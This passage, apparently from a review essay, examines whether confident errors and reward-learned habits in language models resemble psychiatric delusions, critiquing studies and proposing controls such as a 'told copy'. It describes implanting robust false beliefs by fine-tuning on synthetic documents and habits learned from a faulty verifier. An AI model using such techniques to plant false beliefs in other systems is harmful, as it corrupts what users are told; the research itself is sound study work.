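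Changing the weights to correct an error requires more training that penalises the error. A verifier that checks only the final answer neither rewards nor penalises "Certainly", so a model could keep using the word indefinitely without being resistant to correction. A fair test would penalise the habit, measure how much training it takes to remove, and compare that with the training needed to remove an equally strong habit learned from correct feedback.

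### False answers held with high confidence

*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a delusion as a wrong answer that the model is more confident in than it is, on average, in its correct answers to the same set of questions. The paper measures confidence in several ways. The table shows the share of wrong answers that counted as delusions on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

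| Measure of confidence | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability of the answer's tokens** | 25.5% | 31.7% | 23.4% |
| **Agreement among repeated answers** | 20.1% | 17.1% | 41.9% |
| **Model's probability that its answer is true** | 35.3% | 42.5% | 71.9% |
| **Confidence stated with the answer** | 62.0% | 91.8% | 29.8% |

All four measures apply to the same answers, but which model ranks as most deluded depends on the measure. Mistral ranks last by agreement and first by stated confidence, while Qwen does the reverse. The measures therefore do not seem to capture a single underlying conviction.

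The threshold also depends on the model's average confidence in its correct answers. If that average is 55%, a wrong answer at 56% counts as a delusion. Stated confidence can cause a further problem if a model uses only a few values. Suppose its stated confidence is 95% for nine out of ten correct answers and 50% for the tenth. The average is 90.5%, so every wrong answer with a stated confidence of 95% counts as a delusion.

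Xu and colleagues argue that these errors resemble psychiatric delusions because they are harder to remove than other errors. Models were more likely to repeat them when asked to reconsider. Even after fine-tuning on examples of saying "I don't know", models were less likely to replace a confident error with that reply. But we should expect models to change any answer less often when they are more confident in it. A better test would compare the errors with correct answers given with equal confidence. If those answers were just as hard to change, the persistence would not be specific to errors.

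Adding 20 relevant passages to each question reduced Llama-3.1-8B's confident errors from 7.3% to 2.6% of all its answers, and its other errors from 21.5% to 6.9%. In Mistral-7B, confident errors fell by a larger proportion than other errors. A belief that changes this readily with evidence does not meet the DSM's definition of a delusion. However, the models received the passages with the question, so they did not have to give up an answer they had already defended.

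Xu and colleagues trained models on questions about fictional entities and made some of the training answers wrong. Confident errors increased faster when the wrong answers were concentrated on a few alternatives than when they were scattered across many. This fits the difference between systematic and random error. It also makes "delusion" a doubtful name, because a falsehood repeated throughout the training data is the nearest thing a model has to a culturally normal belief, which definitions of delusion usually exclude.

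Some confident errors appeared without any added noise. On average, each one resembled 27 other training questions that all had the same answer. Removing the most similar examples and retraining the model reduced the share of errors that were confident from 9.9% to 3.8%. These models had apparently extended a real pattern too far, rather than finding one in noise.

### Confidence and conviction

A belief held with high confidence can still be easy to change. Suppose one person has seen 10 swans, 9 of them white, and another has seen 1,000, 900 of them white. If they go only by what they have seen, both are 90% confident that the next swan will be white. If each then sees 10 black swans in a row, the first person's confidence falls to 45%, but the second person's falls only to 89%.

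To measure conviction, researchers have to challenge a belief and see what else depends on it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested whether language models applied implanted false facts in other contexts, whether those facts survived scrutiny, and whether the models represented them internally as they would genuine beliefs. Facts implanted by training on synthetic documents did well on all three tests. Prompting the models or editing their internal mechanisms produced shallower or less reliable beliefs.

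Training can therefore give a model a false belief that is robust as well as confident. The belief is not a delusion, because the documents the model learned it from consistently supported it. Applying the same tests to habits and claims learned from faulty rewards would show whether those are equally robust.

Human overconfidence also differs from delusional conviction. *On Metacognition* found that patients with schizophrenia tended to overestimate how many words from a list they would remember. Such misjudgements may contribute to delusions, but someone who expects to remember eight words and remembers five is not deluded.

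### Whether the process is the same

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* sets three conditions for claiming that a machine's state corresponds to a human psychiatric process:

- **Cause.** The machine's history produced the change. Experimenters can show this by comparing it with an identical copy that lacks that history.
- **Alternatives.** Only a process shared with people explains the change.
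- **Correspondence.** The results fit one theory of the human process and not its rivals.

For language models, the most serious alternative explanation is that they are producing plausible continuations of text, based on training data that includes descriptions of how people with psychiatric symptoms behave. In one study, GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation exercise. Three models from other developers were also asked how a person would score after reading the same texts. The models correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes, so the experiment cannot distinguish a state like anxiety from a plausible continuation of the text.

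If training produced the change, the corresponding control is a "told copy", a copy of the model from before the training that reads the training examples or a description of the training but does not undergo it. If the told copy behaves the same way, reading that material may be enough to explain the result.

Research on learned helplessness shows why rival theories matter. Dogs that had been unable to stop electric shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades, two theories could explain this behaviour. The dogs might have learned that their actions were useless, or passivity might be the default response, which animals learn to suppress when they have control. Experimenters eventually distinguished between the theories by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats could end the shocks. The rats still learned to end the shocks, but a day later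 they were passive in a new task, as the default-passivity theory predicted.

None of the 43 studies the paper assessed met all three of its conditions. Eleven fully met the condition on cause, but no study of a text-trained model used a forecast or a told copy to rule out the possibility that the model was just continuing the text. Three studies compared a psychiatric theory with its rivals, but none was conclusive. One of these was about disorganised speech in psychosis, and its results matched neither theory alone. Two language models rated the studies, and no human coders checked the ratings.

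The same conditions give the following results for three kinds of false pattern in models:

| | Cause | Alternatives | Correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting answers with "Certainly"** | The faulty verifier | Ordinary learning from reward is enough to explain it | Not tested |
| **Inventing rules for random numbers** | Partly the wording of the request; the role of training is unknown | The model may be continuing text in which number puzzles have rules | Not tested |
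| **Confident errors about fictional entities** | Partly the wrong answers in the training data | The model may simply have learned those answers | Not tested |

One of the 43 studies, a preprint by one of the paper's authors, has a more suitable design. It paired identical copies of a small language model that performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs, which would happen about once in 65,000 experiments if each copy were equally likely to learn faster. The result suggests that rewards unrelated to behaviour can affect how a model learns later, although slower learning is not a delusion and the study had no told copy.

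Adding the food-allergy task would make this design more relevant to delusion. After the training on rewards, both copies would be shown a series of meals and outcomes in a conversation, and the experimenter would measure how much each outcome changed a copy's estimate of which food was responsible. If the unrelated rewards had made the model overreact to prediction errors, its estimates would move too far after uninformative outcomes. Estimates would instead move too little after contradictory outcomes if the rewards had made the model's expectations too strong. A copy that was only told about the unrelated rewards would show whether reading about them was enough to produce the same result.
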